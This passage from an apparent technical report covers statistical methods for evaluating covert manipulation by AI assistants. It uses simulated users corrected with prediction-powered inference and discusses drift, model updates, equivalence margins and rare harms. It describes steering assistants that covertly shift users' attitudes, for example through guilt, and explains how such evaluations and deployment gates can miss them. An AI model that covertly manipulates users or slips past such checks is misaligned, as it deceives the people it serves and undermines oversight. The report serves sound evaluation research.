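The objection is weaker for large trials. With PPI++, the simulation can be useful before the team knows the simulator's error precisely, and the percentage saving is the same for a cohort of any size if the pool grows in proportion. At ρ = 0.35, the saving is 8 people per arm for a cohort of 60, but about 1,660 per arm for a trial designed to detect the covert effect. The larger trial would save about $186,000 in payments across both arms, although achieving nearly all of that would require a pool of well over 100,000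 people with baseline answers.

Krsteski and colleagues found that the percentage gain shrank as they increased the number of human answers from 50 to 200. This may be partly because two of their three questions had fewer than 700 respondents in total, so moving people into the human sample left fewer to simulate.

The method therefore saves the most in trials that are already large, although it looks most attractive for small cohorts. Hullman and colleagues think the added complexity is easiest to justify when stakes are high and budgets are tight, as in health research. A developer testing for covert persuasion of millions of users could make the same case, but it would need to start with a cohort of thousands.

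## How can drift be detected?

*Drift* is a change over time in the gap between simulated and real outcomes. A team can look for it by measuring that gap at every wave and by rerunning a fixed set of simulated users whenever a model changes. But a small cohort will reveal only large drift. In the steering arm of the worked example, the simulated counterparts overshoot the real outcomes by 3 points at week 2 and by 8 points at week 8, a drift of 5 points. With 60 people, the team would miss a true drift of that size about half the time.

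### What the rectifier survives

The rectifier keeps working as long as any change affects the cohort's and the pool's counterparts equally, and the real outcomes still describe the people and the assistant being studied.

| What changes | Does the existing rectifier still work? | What the team has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users lose their persona or memory during a run | Yes, for the week in which the team estimated it | Estimate a separate rectifier for each week |
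| The model that plays the users | No, but the real outcomes remain usable | Simulate the cohort and the pool again |
| The assistant under test | No | Follow real people with the new version |
| Real people grow wary, bored or attached during the trial | Yes, for that week and for people in a similar study | Estimate a separate rectifier for each week |
| The public changes after the trial | No | Recruit a new cohort |

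If every simulated user lost its persona halfway through the 24 sessions, both groups of counterparts would become inaccurate together. The week-8 rectifier would remove the average error, though ρ would probably fall. A rectifier from another week would not correct this error. If the team added the week-2 rectifier of −3 to the pool's week-8 average of 12.0, it would get 9.0 points for the steering arm instead of 4.0.

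After an update to the simulator, the team can keep its human data but has to simulate both the cohort and the pool again. Suppose the update made every counterpart in the steering arm move 3 points further. If the team simulated only the pool again and kept the old rectifier, its estimate for that arm would be 7.0 points, which is 3 too high. An update could also happen partway through the simulation, so the team can run the cohort's and the pool's counterparts in random order, which makes the update affect about the same share of each.

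An update to the assistant is more serious, because the cohort's outcomes come from using the old version. The old correction would apply to the new version only if the simulator's error stayed the same.

### Personas that fade

The best evidence on persona loss comes from conversations in which models play people with ADHD, a condition with standard questionnaires for both patients and observers. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase et al., 2026) reports 1,370 such conversations with seven models. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model answered a questionnaire in character, and three models rated its behaviour from the transcript. Between turns 6 and 18, the self-reported score for personas with strong symptoms rose by 0.2 points on a 36-point scale, while the rated score fell by 3.5. For personas with moderate symptoms, the self-reported score did not change and the rated score fell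 by 2.4.

A questionnaire can therefore miss persona loss, which matters for the worked example because its outcome is a questionnaire answer. A counterpart might keep answering the questionnaire like a sceptical retired teacher while chatting like a generic assistant, and the steering assistant would then be responding to the generic chat.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), a later study by members of the same group, found a much larger loss. Four models played students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Without any reminder, the average symptom rating fell from 27.5 after four turns to 7.6 at the end, on a 54-point scale. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the rating method may explain part of the difference. Judges in the later study saw only the latest four turns, whereas those in the earlier one saw the whole conversation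 so far, including the early turns when the persona was strongest.

Leins and colleagues also tested remedies, all of which slowed the decline but none of which stopped it. Repeating the full persona prompt slowed the later decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22–27%. In the most effective remedy, a separate model compared recent ratings with the first ones and wrote a specific instruction, such as to show more distraction. This slowed the decline by 87%, although some of that gain may be specific to the test because the instructions targeted the same symptoms that the judges rated. A team can use any of these remedies with PPI if it treats the cohort's and the pool's counterparts identically.

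Both studies cover single conversations. In an eight-week simulation, each session starts with the persona prompt again, which may restore the persona, but summaries of earlier sessions could carry mistakes forward. Training might reduce drift over longer runs. In *Point of Order* (2025), which simulates civic meetings, fine-tuning reduced the average change in how recognisable each speaker was from 0.128 to 0.080.

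To check for persona loss, a team can adapt the procedure in *SPASM* (2026), in which a simulated user answers the same probe questions before a conversation and at intervals during it. A language model converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and the distance from the first answer measures the drift. In the worked example, the team could ask each week about the person's job, their reasons for using AI and something they mentioned in an earlier session. It should ask these questions in a copy of the conversation so that they don't influence later sessions, and also rate the simulated user's behaviour in its latest messages. Stable answers alone don't prove that a simulated user is realistic, since Hong and colleagues found that some simulated users' recorded attitudes never change.

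### Updates to the models

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) checked 189 commercial model services for unannounced updates every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. At that rate, 0.86 per service per year, any one model would have roughly a one-in-eight chance of changing during an eight-week study. The 14 services run by the hosting company Fireworks showed nine of the suspected changes, and the 19 OpenAI services showed none. The researchers could not confirm the changes. Two hosting companies said they couldn't share details, though one said it makes changes regularly.

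Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. This doesn't show that open-weight models change more often, because most of the services offered them. But a team that uses an open-weight model can still get silent updates unless it runs the model on its own machines.

To run the test, the team sends the model a single letter many times and records the probabilities it assigns to the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). To compare two periods, the team averages each token's log probability within each period and takes the mean absolute difference between the averages. It then shuffles the responses between the periods many times, recalculating the difference each time. If few shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, the model has probably changed. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. However, only 23% of the services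 that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on a large model marketplace returned these probabilities. The test can also detect a single step of fine-tuning, which means many of its alarms will be for changes too small to matter.

An update can make a simulator worse. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, built simulated people from real respondents' answers to one psychological questionnaire and had the simulated people complete another. They checked whether the two questionnaires' correlation had the same sign as it did among 2,058 real people. On a fixed set of 14 questionnaire pairs, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each matched the sign for 13, but the newer Llama 3.3 matched it for only 10. The difference is just three pairs, and the researchers treat the exact ranking as only indicative, but it is still a good reason to repeat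 the check after each release. Few teams seem to do so, since studies of simulated survey respondents usually report only one version of each model, according to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026).

A team can apply the same idea to manipulation with a frozen set of counterparts:

1. Before the trial, choose 400 counterparts at random from the pool and save their profiles, prompts and settings.
2. Run them in both arms with a copy of each assistant that will not change.
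3. After any update to the simulator, run them again with the same assistants.
4. Compare the average outcome in each arm, and the spread of outcomes, with the earlier run.
5. If they differ by more than a limit set in advance, simulate the whole cohort and pool again and estimate new rectifiers.

Even if two runs of the same counterpart were unrelated, the standard error of the change in each arm would be √(2 × 10²/400) ≈ 0.7 points, so the team would detect a 2-point shift 80% of the time. Each run of the frozen set takes 19,200 sessions and would cost about $21 with UserLM-2.0 and $39,000 with GPT-5.6-Sol.

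A frozen set shows whether the simulator's behaviour has changed but not whether its error has grown. To measure the error, the team has to run the cohort's 120 simulated counterparts with the new version and compare their results with the cohort's real outcomes. It should do this even if the frozen set's averages are unchanged, because ρ could have fallen.

The team can also use the frozen set to test an update to the assistant, as long as nothing else changes, including the simulator. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block a model update until it meets set standards. A gate based on simulated users could block an assistant that has become more manipulative toward them, but passing it wouldn't show that the assistant is safe for people.

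### People who change during the study

Real people's reactions can change in opposite directions in different arms of a trial. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, ratings of how engaging the models were fell by 0.17 points per session for relationship-seeking models and rose by 0.19 for colder ones. If a simulator's ratings stayed constant, its error would grow in both arms, with opposite signs.

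The study itself can cause some of the change. Participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access to the model. Simulated users might show no such rise unless their prompts said the study was ending, and people using a commercial assistant wouldn't face the same deadline.

New participants can help separate these causes. If a second group starts in week 5, the team can compare the simulator's error at each group's sixth session. A difference suggests that something outside the study has changed, such as the news or the assistant. Comparing the two groups in the same calendar week instead shows the effect of having taken part for longer. Kirk and colleagues made a similar comparison with their single-session trial.

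### Measuring drift between waves

To measure drift, the team asks real people and their simulated counterparts the attitude question at each wave. The simulation's error for each person is the counterpart's change since baseline minus the person's own change. The team then calculates how much this error has changed for each person and averages those changes within each arm.

The calculation should include only people who answered at both waves. In the earlier dropout example, losing 12 sceptical people changed the steering arm's rectifier from −8.0 to −5.5 points. That would look like a drift of 2.5 points, although nobody's error had changed.

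In the worked example, the errors have a standard deviation of 19 points, and people's errors at weeks 2 and 8 have a correlation of 0.5. If the standard deviation is the same in both weeks, the variance of the change is 19² + 19² − 2 × 0.5 × 19² = 361. With 60 people, the standard error of the mean change is √(361/60) ≈ 2.5 points. The estimated drift is 8 − 3 = 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 9.8.

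This result is barely significant. A true drift of 5 points is about two standard errors, which is right at the threshold for significance, so random error would push the estimate below the threshold in about half of similar cohorts. The true drift would have to be about 7 points for the study to detect it 80% of the time.

Showing that drift has biased the manipulation effect is even harder, because the bias depends on the *difference* in drift between the arms. The standard error of this difference is 3.5 points, so the difference would have to be nearly 10 points to be detected with 80% power.

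The team can estimate drift more precisely by using every wave. It can plot each arm's average error against session number, fit a straight line to each person's errors and average the slopes. With eight weekly measurements, the standard error for the change between weeks 2 and 8 would fall to about 1.6 points, if drift is steady and errors in any two weeks correlate at 0.5. Both assumptions are optimistic. Errors in neighbouring weeks are probably more alike than errors weeks apart, which reduces the gain. Drift may not be steady either, since Leins and colleagues' unassisted personas lost 20 points, roughly 8 of them by turn 8.

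The shape of the plot can also suggest what caused the drift. Persona loss would probably appear as a gradual change with session number, and a model update as a jump on a particular date. If everyone starts on the same day, session number and date rise together and the team can't separate their effects. Staggering the start dates over a few weeks avoids this.

### Why "no significant drift" proves little

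If the team had found a drift of 3 points instead of 5, the 95% interval would run from −1.8 to 7.8. The result would not be significant, but it would still be compatible with a drift larger than the manipulation effect the team is trying to measure.

Leins and colleagues found no significant overall difference between their six conditions at the first measurement, before any reminder could have had an effect, but they say this does not show the conditions were equivalent. A separate analysis found that one condition started slightly lower than the group without reminders.

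An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof on the claim that drift is acceptably small. The team first chooses a margin, the largest drift it could tolerate, and accepts the claim only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin of zero. This is equivalent to running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against drift above the margin and one against drift below its negative. When the true drift is modest, a small, noisy study usually detects no drift with an ordinary test, but it also usually fails an equivalence test.

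With 60 people, the 90% interval is the estimate ± 4.0 points, so the team could not demonstrate equivalence within 3 points even if the estimated drift were zero. The table shows what each margin would require.

| Margin | Chance that 60 people pass if there is no drift | People per arm for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| ±2 points | 0% | about 770 |
| ±3 points | 0% | about 345 |
| ±5 points | 31% | about 125 |
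| ±7.2 points | 80% | 60 |

The margin should depend on the decision. If a 4-point manipulation effect would stop a release, a 7-point margin is too wide to be useful, and the team should admit that it can't rule out important drift. The team must also set the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise it could choose one just wide enough to pass.

In the worked example, the 90% interval for the drift runs from 1.0 to 9.0 points. With a margin of 5 points, the team can tell that there is some drift, but not whether it is tolerable. It should use the week-8 rectifier for the week-8 estimate, as it would have to anyway, and not use the simulation to forecast later weeks.

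### Looking more than once

A team that compares each of weeks 2 to 8 with week 1 makes seven tests. If these were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one would give a false alarm 30% of the time. The tests share data, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. Dividing the 5% by seven solves this problem but reduces the chance of detecting a 5-point drift in any one comparison from about half to about a quarter. With a small cohort, it is better to choose one comparison in advance, such as week 2 with week 8, and use the others only to describe the pattern.

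If new people keep joining, the team can use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with a stated probability, such as 95%. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. With a confidence sequence, the team can check after each new result and stop at any time, but the intervals are wider. The large-sample versions described in *Confidence Horizons* (2026) also require enough data before the first check.

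*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) applies the idea to corrected estimates. It combines a confidence sequence for the average prediction with one for the rectifier, which is the average gap between human judgements and predictions. A team could monitor the rectifier's confidence sequence to look for drift.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines PPI with repeated testing. At each step, the method estimates a model's error rate from one new human label and 15 unlabelled cases, then averages this estimate with all earlier ones. It raises an alarm when the lower limit for the running average exceeds the upper limit for the original error rate by more than a set tolerance. The tolerance has the same purpose as an equivalence margin, but here an alarm requires evidence that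 the change exceeds the tolerance.

In a test on a question-answering model, harder questions were introduced at step 200, and the true running error crossed the limit at step 280. With PPI, the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using human labels alone. That saved about 30 labels, but detection still took about 220 labels after the error crossed the limit, nearly twice the number of people in the worked example's cohort. The method also assumes new, independent cases at each step, so a team can't simply feed it weekly answers from the same 60 people.

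Monitoring simulated outcomes alone would be faster but unreliable. In one experiment, *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) gradually corrupted the data to imitate drift. Corrected predictions revealed the change much sooner than human labels alone, but uncorrected predictions signalled drift with very high confidence before the change was large enough to count as drift.

### When to refresh the cohort

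Long-running surveys regularly add new people. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024* (Partheymüller, Kritzinger and Wagner, 2025) describes an Austrian election panel that interviewed about 3,000 people in each of 23 waves. The average participant took part in about six waves, so the organisers recruited continuously, especially from groups that had become too small. People over 40 stayed for two to three more waves than people in their thirties. *Health in Germany* describes a national health panel whose organisers plan to draw a new sample every two years because the population itself changes.

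Targeted recruitment makes the new cohort differ from the pool, so a team using PPI would need to weight the results. In the Austrian panel, demographic weights increased the variance by an average of 46%. With the same increase, a cohort of 60 would give estimates about as precise as an unweighted cohort of 41. Drawing newcomers at random from an up-to-date pool avoids most of this loss of precision.

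A team running a manipulation evaluation should base its rules for collecting new data on which changes the rectifier can withstand. If the simulator is updated, the team needs to run new simulations but doesn't need to recruit new people, whereas a substantial update to the assistant requires a new cohort. Even without an update, the team should set an expiry date for its human data, because public opinion on the policy and people's experience with AI will change. It should fix these rules in advance so that it can't keep recruiting until it likes the result.

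At the rates Velez and colleagues paid, replacing the cohort twice a year would cost $13,440 a year in payments. The team could instead start 15 people every week, which would keep 120 in progress and cost about $43,700 a year. A rectifier based on the latest 120 people to finish would then be at most a few months out of date. Using only the latest 60 would make it more current but increase its standard error by about 40%.

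Refreshing the rectifier with a new cohort is a poor way to test whether the old one is still accurate. With 60 people per arm in each cohort, the standard error of the difference between the old and new rectifiers is 3.5 points, so the team could reliably detect only a change of nearly 10 points or more. The new cohort is useful mainly because it provides a current rectifier, whether or not the old one has drifted.

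## Can the correction be carried to models, groups or periods without human data?

A correction from one trial applies to another assistant, group or period only if the simulator makes the same average error there. PPI removes the error the team measured, so its guarantee covers the population the cohort came from, the assistants those people used and the week they answered. Applying the correction beyond those conditions requires an extra assumption, which is usually hard to check without new human data.

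If the team adds an old rectifier to a new simulated average, the result has a bias:

bias = simulator's average error in the new setting − its average error in the old one

Suppose the team in the worked example simulates a second steering assistant and has no human data on it. The simulated users move 9.0 points, and the old rectifier of −8.0 lowers this to 1.0, which is how far people moved with the unmodified assistant. But the new assistant works mainly through guilt, and simulated users respond too weakly to guilt, so they overshoot by only 2 points instead of 8. Real people would move 7.0 points. The new assistant would look harmless although it is more manipulative than the one the team tested, and the confidence interval would not reflect this error because it allows only for sampling error.

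Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, warn that sharing rectifiers between tasks causes bias if the tasks' errors differ even mildly. The table shows what the team would have to assume for each kind of extension.

| Extension | Extra assumption | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Another group | People with the same recorded characteristics respond alike in both groups, and the cohort includes some of every kind | A trait the team didn't record, such as trust in AI |
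| Another assistant | The simulator's average error is the same, or the tested assistants show how much it varies | A tactic to which simulated users respond unrealistically |
| A longer period | The whole long-term effect passes through the short-term outcomes | People discover the manipulation later |
| Rare harm | The simulator catches a known share of the people who would come to harm | The cohort contains no cases to test this on |

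### New groups

Suppose 20 of the 60 people in the steering arm are over 50 and move 11 points on average, while the 40 younger people move 2. The average for the whole arm is then 5.0 points. If two-thirds of the assistant's actual users are over 50, the average across all its users would be 8.0 points.

Reweighting works here as it does for dropout. People over 50 make up a third of the arm but two-thirds of the users, so each of them gets a weight of 2 and each younger person gets a weight of 0.5. This gives the 8.0 points.

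Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine weights with a model that predicts real outcomes from simulated ones and personal characteristics:

estimate = average prediction in the new group + weighted average of (real outcome − prediction) in the cohort

To allow for dropout, the method also divides each person's weight by their probability of finishing. "Doubly robust" means that the estimate is valid if either the weights or the predictions are good enough. Suppose the model wrongly predicts 4 points for younger people and 8 for older ones, which averages 6.7 points for the actual users. In the cohort, its predictions are 2 points too high for younger people and 3 too low for older ones. With the right weights, they are too low by 1.3 points on average, and adding this to 6.7 brings the estimate back to 8.0. If the predictions were right for both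 age groups, the errors would average zero with any weights based on age. With the wrong predictions and no weights, the estimate would be 6.3.

Guerdan and colleagues developed the method for human ratings of AI responses, with a language model simulating raters of different backgrounds. They tested it on three datasets in which the raters and conversations differed from the target and some raters dropped out. On average, nominal 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true value 3%, 0% and 1% of the time, while those from the best doubly robust version contained it 100%, 93% and 86% of the time. Coverage depends heavily on how researchers estimate the weights. A version that estimated the two parts of the weights separately had only 32% coverage on the hardest dataset.

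One of the test datasets was entirely synthetic, and in another GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings. The method also has to learn both the weights and the predictions from data, which would be difficult with 60 people per arm and a long questionnaire.

Weighting cannot represent a group that is absent from the cohort. If the trial included nobody over 50, the estimate for the two-thirds of users in that age group would be the model's uncorrected prediction. The team can instead give a range. If the cohort's estimate of 3.2 points holds for 90% of users, and the effect on the missing 10% could be anywhere from −20 to +40 points, the overall effect lies between 0.9 and 6.9 points, before accounting for sampling error.

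Including every group still isn't enough if people in the cohort differ from others of the same age and background, for instance by trusting AI more. Guerdan and colleagues have to assume there are no such differences.

### New assistants

Evaluators may be tempted to skip the correction for a new assistant if the simulator did well on earlier ones. According to Ludwig and colleagues, a language model's output can be used in place of human data only if the model did not see the answers in training and its errors are unrelated to the variables under study.

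To look for such *training leakage*, they took a sample of 10,000 descriptions of bills from the US Congress, gave GPT-4o the first half of each description and asked it to complete the rest. It reproduced 344 exactly, and still reproduced 330 when told to ignore anything after the bill's introduction.

Leakage does little harm to ordinary PPI, but it becomes a problem when the team applies the correction to a new assistant. If the simulator was trained on people's responses to the old assistant, its error there would be unusually small. It can't have been trained on responses to the new assistant, because no human trial of that assistant took place. The safest remedy is to use a simulator whose developer published its weights before the human trial began. Ludwig and colleagues add that researchers now caution against sending test data to commercial models, because companies may use the data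 to train later versions.

The condition on errors is harder to meet. In a comparison of assistants, the variable under study is which assistant people used, so the simulator's average error must be the same for every assistant. Even small errors bias the comparison if they are positive for one assistant and negative for another.

Ludwig and colleagues had five models classify financial headlines as good or bad news, using nine prompts, and related the labels to later stock returns. Changing the model or the prompt changed the size of the estimated relationship and sometimes its direction. Agreement between several simulators wouldn't show that they are right, because models have overlapping training data and can share the same errors.

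Robotics researchers have a similar problem with simulators that predict robot performance. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions that agreement with real trials validates a simulator only for the control policies researchers tested. Updating a policy can require validating the simulator again, even if the simulator hasn't changed.

Old human data can still make estimates from a small new sample more precise. Emmenegger and colleagues developed a method for many related tasks, which here could be ten assistants. For each assistant, the team would use human data on the other nine to learn how to predict real outcomes from simulated ones, then correct the result with human data on that assistant. Poor predictions would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it.

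In large samples, however, the method improves on PPI++ only if the relationship between simulated and real outcomes is curved, for instance if real people shift by at most 10 points while simulated users shift further. Moving all the simulated outcomes up or down, or rescaling them, does not improve on PPI++.

### Treating assistants as the sample

The team could also estimate how much the simulator's error varies between assistants. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses this approach to judge how well models predict human behaviour in settings without human data. The settings with human data must be a random sample from the whole population of settings, and the uncertainty includes the variation between settings.

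Each assistant then counts as one observation of the simulator's error, however many people used it. Suppose large trials of three assistants show that the simulation overstated their effects by 7, 2 and 6 points. The average error is 5 points and the standard deviation is 2.6. If the errors are normally distributed, the 95% prediction interval for a fourth assistant's error is:

5 ± 4.30 × 2.6 × √(1 + 1/3), or about 5 ± 13 points

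The multiplier is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96 because three observations give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the simulated effect of the fourth assistant is 9 points, the corrected estimate is 4 points, with an interval from −9 to 17. Following more people with the same three assistants wouldn't narrow the interval. Ten assistants with the same spread would reduce the margin to ±6.3 points, and even an unlimited number would reduce it only to ±5.2, because the error differs between assistants.

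A developer's next assistant is also not a random draw from its previous ones, because it may be more capable or trained differently. The team can create a random draw by listing, say, 30 combinations of model and steering instruction in advance and randomly choosing ten for human testing. Hullman and colleagues describe the same solution for simulated experiments. The results then apply to the other 20 combinations on the list, but not to models released later.

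Testing every assistant on people may be more realistic than it sounds. If ten steering assistants use the same underlying model, they can all be compared with one arm that uses the unmodified model. With 60 people per arm, participant payments for a single eight-week trial would total about $37,000, but each estimated effect would still have a margin of error of about 7 points.

### Longer periods

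The simplest way to project eight-week results to a year is to run the simulation longer and keep the week-8 rectifier. This assumes the simulator's error stops growing after week 8. If the drift in the worked example continued at the same rate, the steering arm's error would grow from 8 points to about 45 after a year.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, project from real short-term outcomes instead. Their method needs an older dataset that contains both short-term and long-term outcomes:

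1. In the older data, estimate how short-term outcomes and background characteristics predict the long-term outcome.
2. Use this relationship to predict a long-term outcome for each person in the trial. The prediction is the *surrogate index*.
3. Compare the average prediction in the two arms.

Athey and colleagues tried this on a job training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one location and predicted them using data from three others. Six quarters of employment, earnings and benefits data were enough to produce an estimate close to the programme's measured effect over nine years. The standard error of the employment estimate was also 35% smaller than with the long-term data.

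The method requires random assignment, or something equivalent, and two stronger assumptions. *Surrogacy* means the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term outcomes. *Comparability* means short-term outcomes predict long-term ones the same way in both datasets. The team can't test surrogacy with these two datasets, because one lacks the long-term outcomes and the other doesn't record who received the treatment.

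Manipulation could easily violate surrogacy. Suppose older survey data show that people keep half of an eight-week change in attitude after a year. In the worked example, the steering arm moved 5.0 points and the unmodified arm moved 1.0, so the index would predict 2.5 and 0.5 points after a year, an effect of 2.0. But suppose a third of the people in the steering arm later discover the steering, react against it and end up 5 points from where they started in the opposite direction. The steering arm's average would be zero, and the true effect would be −0.5 points. The index would have the wrong sign because the discovery affects attitudes at one year without affecting them at week 8.

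The error can also go the other way if an assistant leaves attitudes unchanged at week 8 but makes people trust it more, so that its later arguments have a larger effect. Measuring trust and suspicion as additional short-term outcomes would help with both problems, except where people discover the manipulation only after the study ends.

Hidden differences between people can also make the index overstate long-term effects, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. For example, people who change their minds unprompted may be unusually interested in politics and keep moving in the same direction for that reason, while a change caused by an assistant might fade much faster. The paper also describes the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention.

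A surrogate index worked well in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), where after the first month its estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), some technology companies use a cruder method, treating the short-run effect on a metric, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, as the long-run effect on the same metric.

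No single conversion factor seems to fit persuasion, because its effects have faded at different rates in different studies. The best older dataset would be a trial of AI persuasion with a one-year follow-up. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of short-term measures that have matched long-term results in several studies, and evaluators could start such a library for manipulation.

### Rare and concentrated harm

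If none of the 60 people in the steering arm suffers serious harm, the team can rule out only rates above about 5%, or 50,000 in every million users. At a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)^60, which is 5% when p is 4.9%. To rule out rates above 1 in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 people in that arm with no cases, and about $168,000 for payments.

PPI would give a far more reassuring answer. If no real or simulated user comes to harm, every difference between real and simulated outcomes is zero, so the formula gives a rate of 0% with no margin of error. That answer is wrong because the normal approximation behind the formula is not valid when there are no cases.

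More simulation can't lower the 5% bound, because the simulator may miss people who would come to harm. Suppose 0.1% of simulated users come to harm. If the simulator catches 90% of the real people who would, the true rate is at most 0.11%. If it catches only 2% of them, the true rate could be 5%. No one in the cohort came to harm, so the team can't tell which catch rate is closer to the truth.

An average can also hide harm to a small minority. If a steering assistant moved 1% of people by 40 points and had no effect on anyone else, the manipulation effect would be 0.4 points, far too small for the cohort to detect. A group of 60 would include none of the affected people 55% of the time.

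The problem is worse if the people at risk can't take part. Suppose 2% of users have a mental health condition and one in five of them would suffer serious harm. That is 4,000 people in every million users. Multi-week trials usually exclude people with such conditions, and reweighting the remaining participants can't make up for their absence.

Simulated vulnerable users are still useful for testing how the assistant behaves, because its replies to them are real. If the assistant encourages a simulated user's delusions, the developer has good reason to fix that behaviour even without knowing how many people it would harm.

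### Ranking and screening

Uncorrected simulation can help evaluators decide what to test on people, because ranking the options only requires the simulated effects to be in roughly the right order, even if their sizes are exaggerated.

Published results suggest that such rankings are informative but coarse. Hullman and colleagues describe four simulated experiments on situations such as bargaining and auctions. The simulations got the direction of 10 of 12 effects right, and the two they got wrong were among the smaller ones.

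Dou and colleagues used their best simulators to rank 18 assistants, although people had rated only nine. In the writing task, people rated seven of the nine similarly and the other two, both small models, lower. Simulated and human ratings may therefore agree well in that task partly because the simulators could tell those two from the rest, which is much easier than ranking assistants of similar quality.

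The correlation between simulated and real effects gives a rough idea of how often the simulation will rank conditions correctly. If both effects are normally distributed with correlation r, the simulation puts two randomly chosen conditions in the right order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. This probability is 82% for the correlation of 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues found, and 67% for the correlation of 0.5 from the comparison of 156 experiments. Five versions of the same assistant would probably differ much less than those experiments did, so the simulation would order them less reliably.

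Simulation works better for screening many conditions than for choosing between two similar ones. If the team simulates twenty steering instructions, the one with the strongest effect on people would typically be 1.9 standard deviations above the average instruction. If simulated and human effects have a correlation of 0.5, the instruction that ranks first in the simulation would typically be 0.9 standard deviations above average in its effect on people. Choosing that instruction is much better than choosing one at random, but the strongest instruction could easily rank lower in the simulation.

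For a safety evaluation, the team should therefore also test some low-ranked instructions. It could include the top four in the human trial, plus four drawn at random from the remaining sixteen. With 60 people in each of the eight steering arms and 60 in one shared unmodified arm, payments would total about $30,000. If four of the sixteen low-ranked instructions had strong effects on people, the draw would have a 73% chance of including at least one of them. However, with only 60 people per arm, the team could detect only a large effect.
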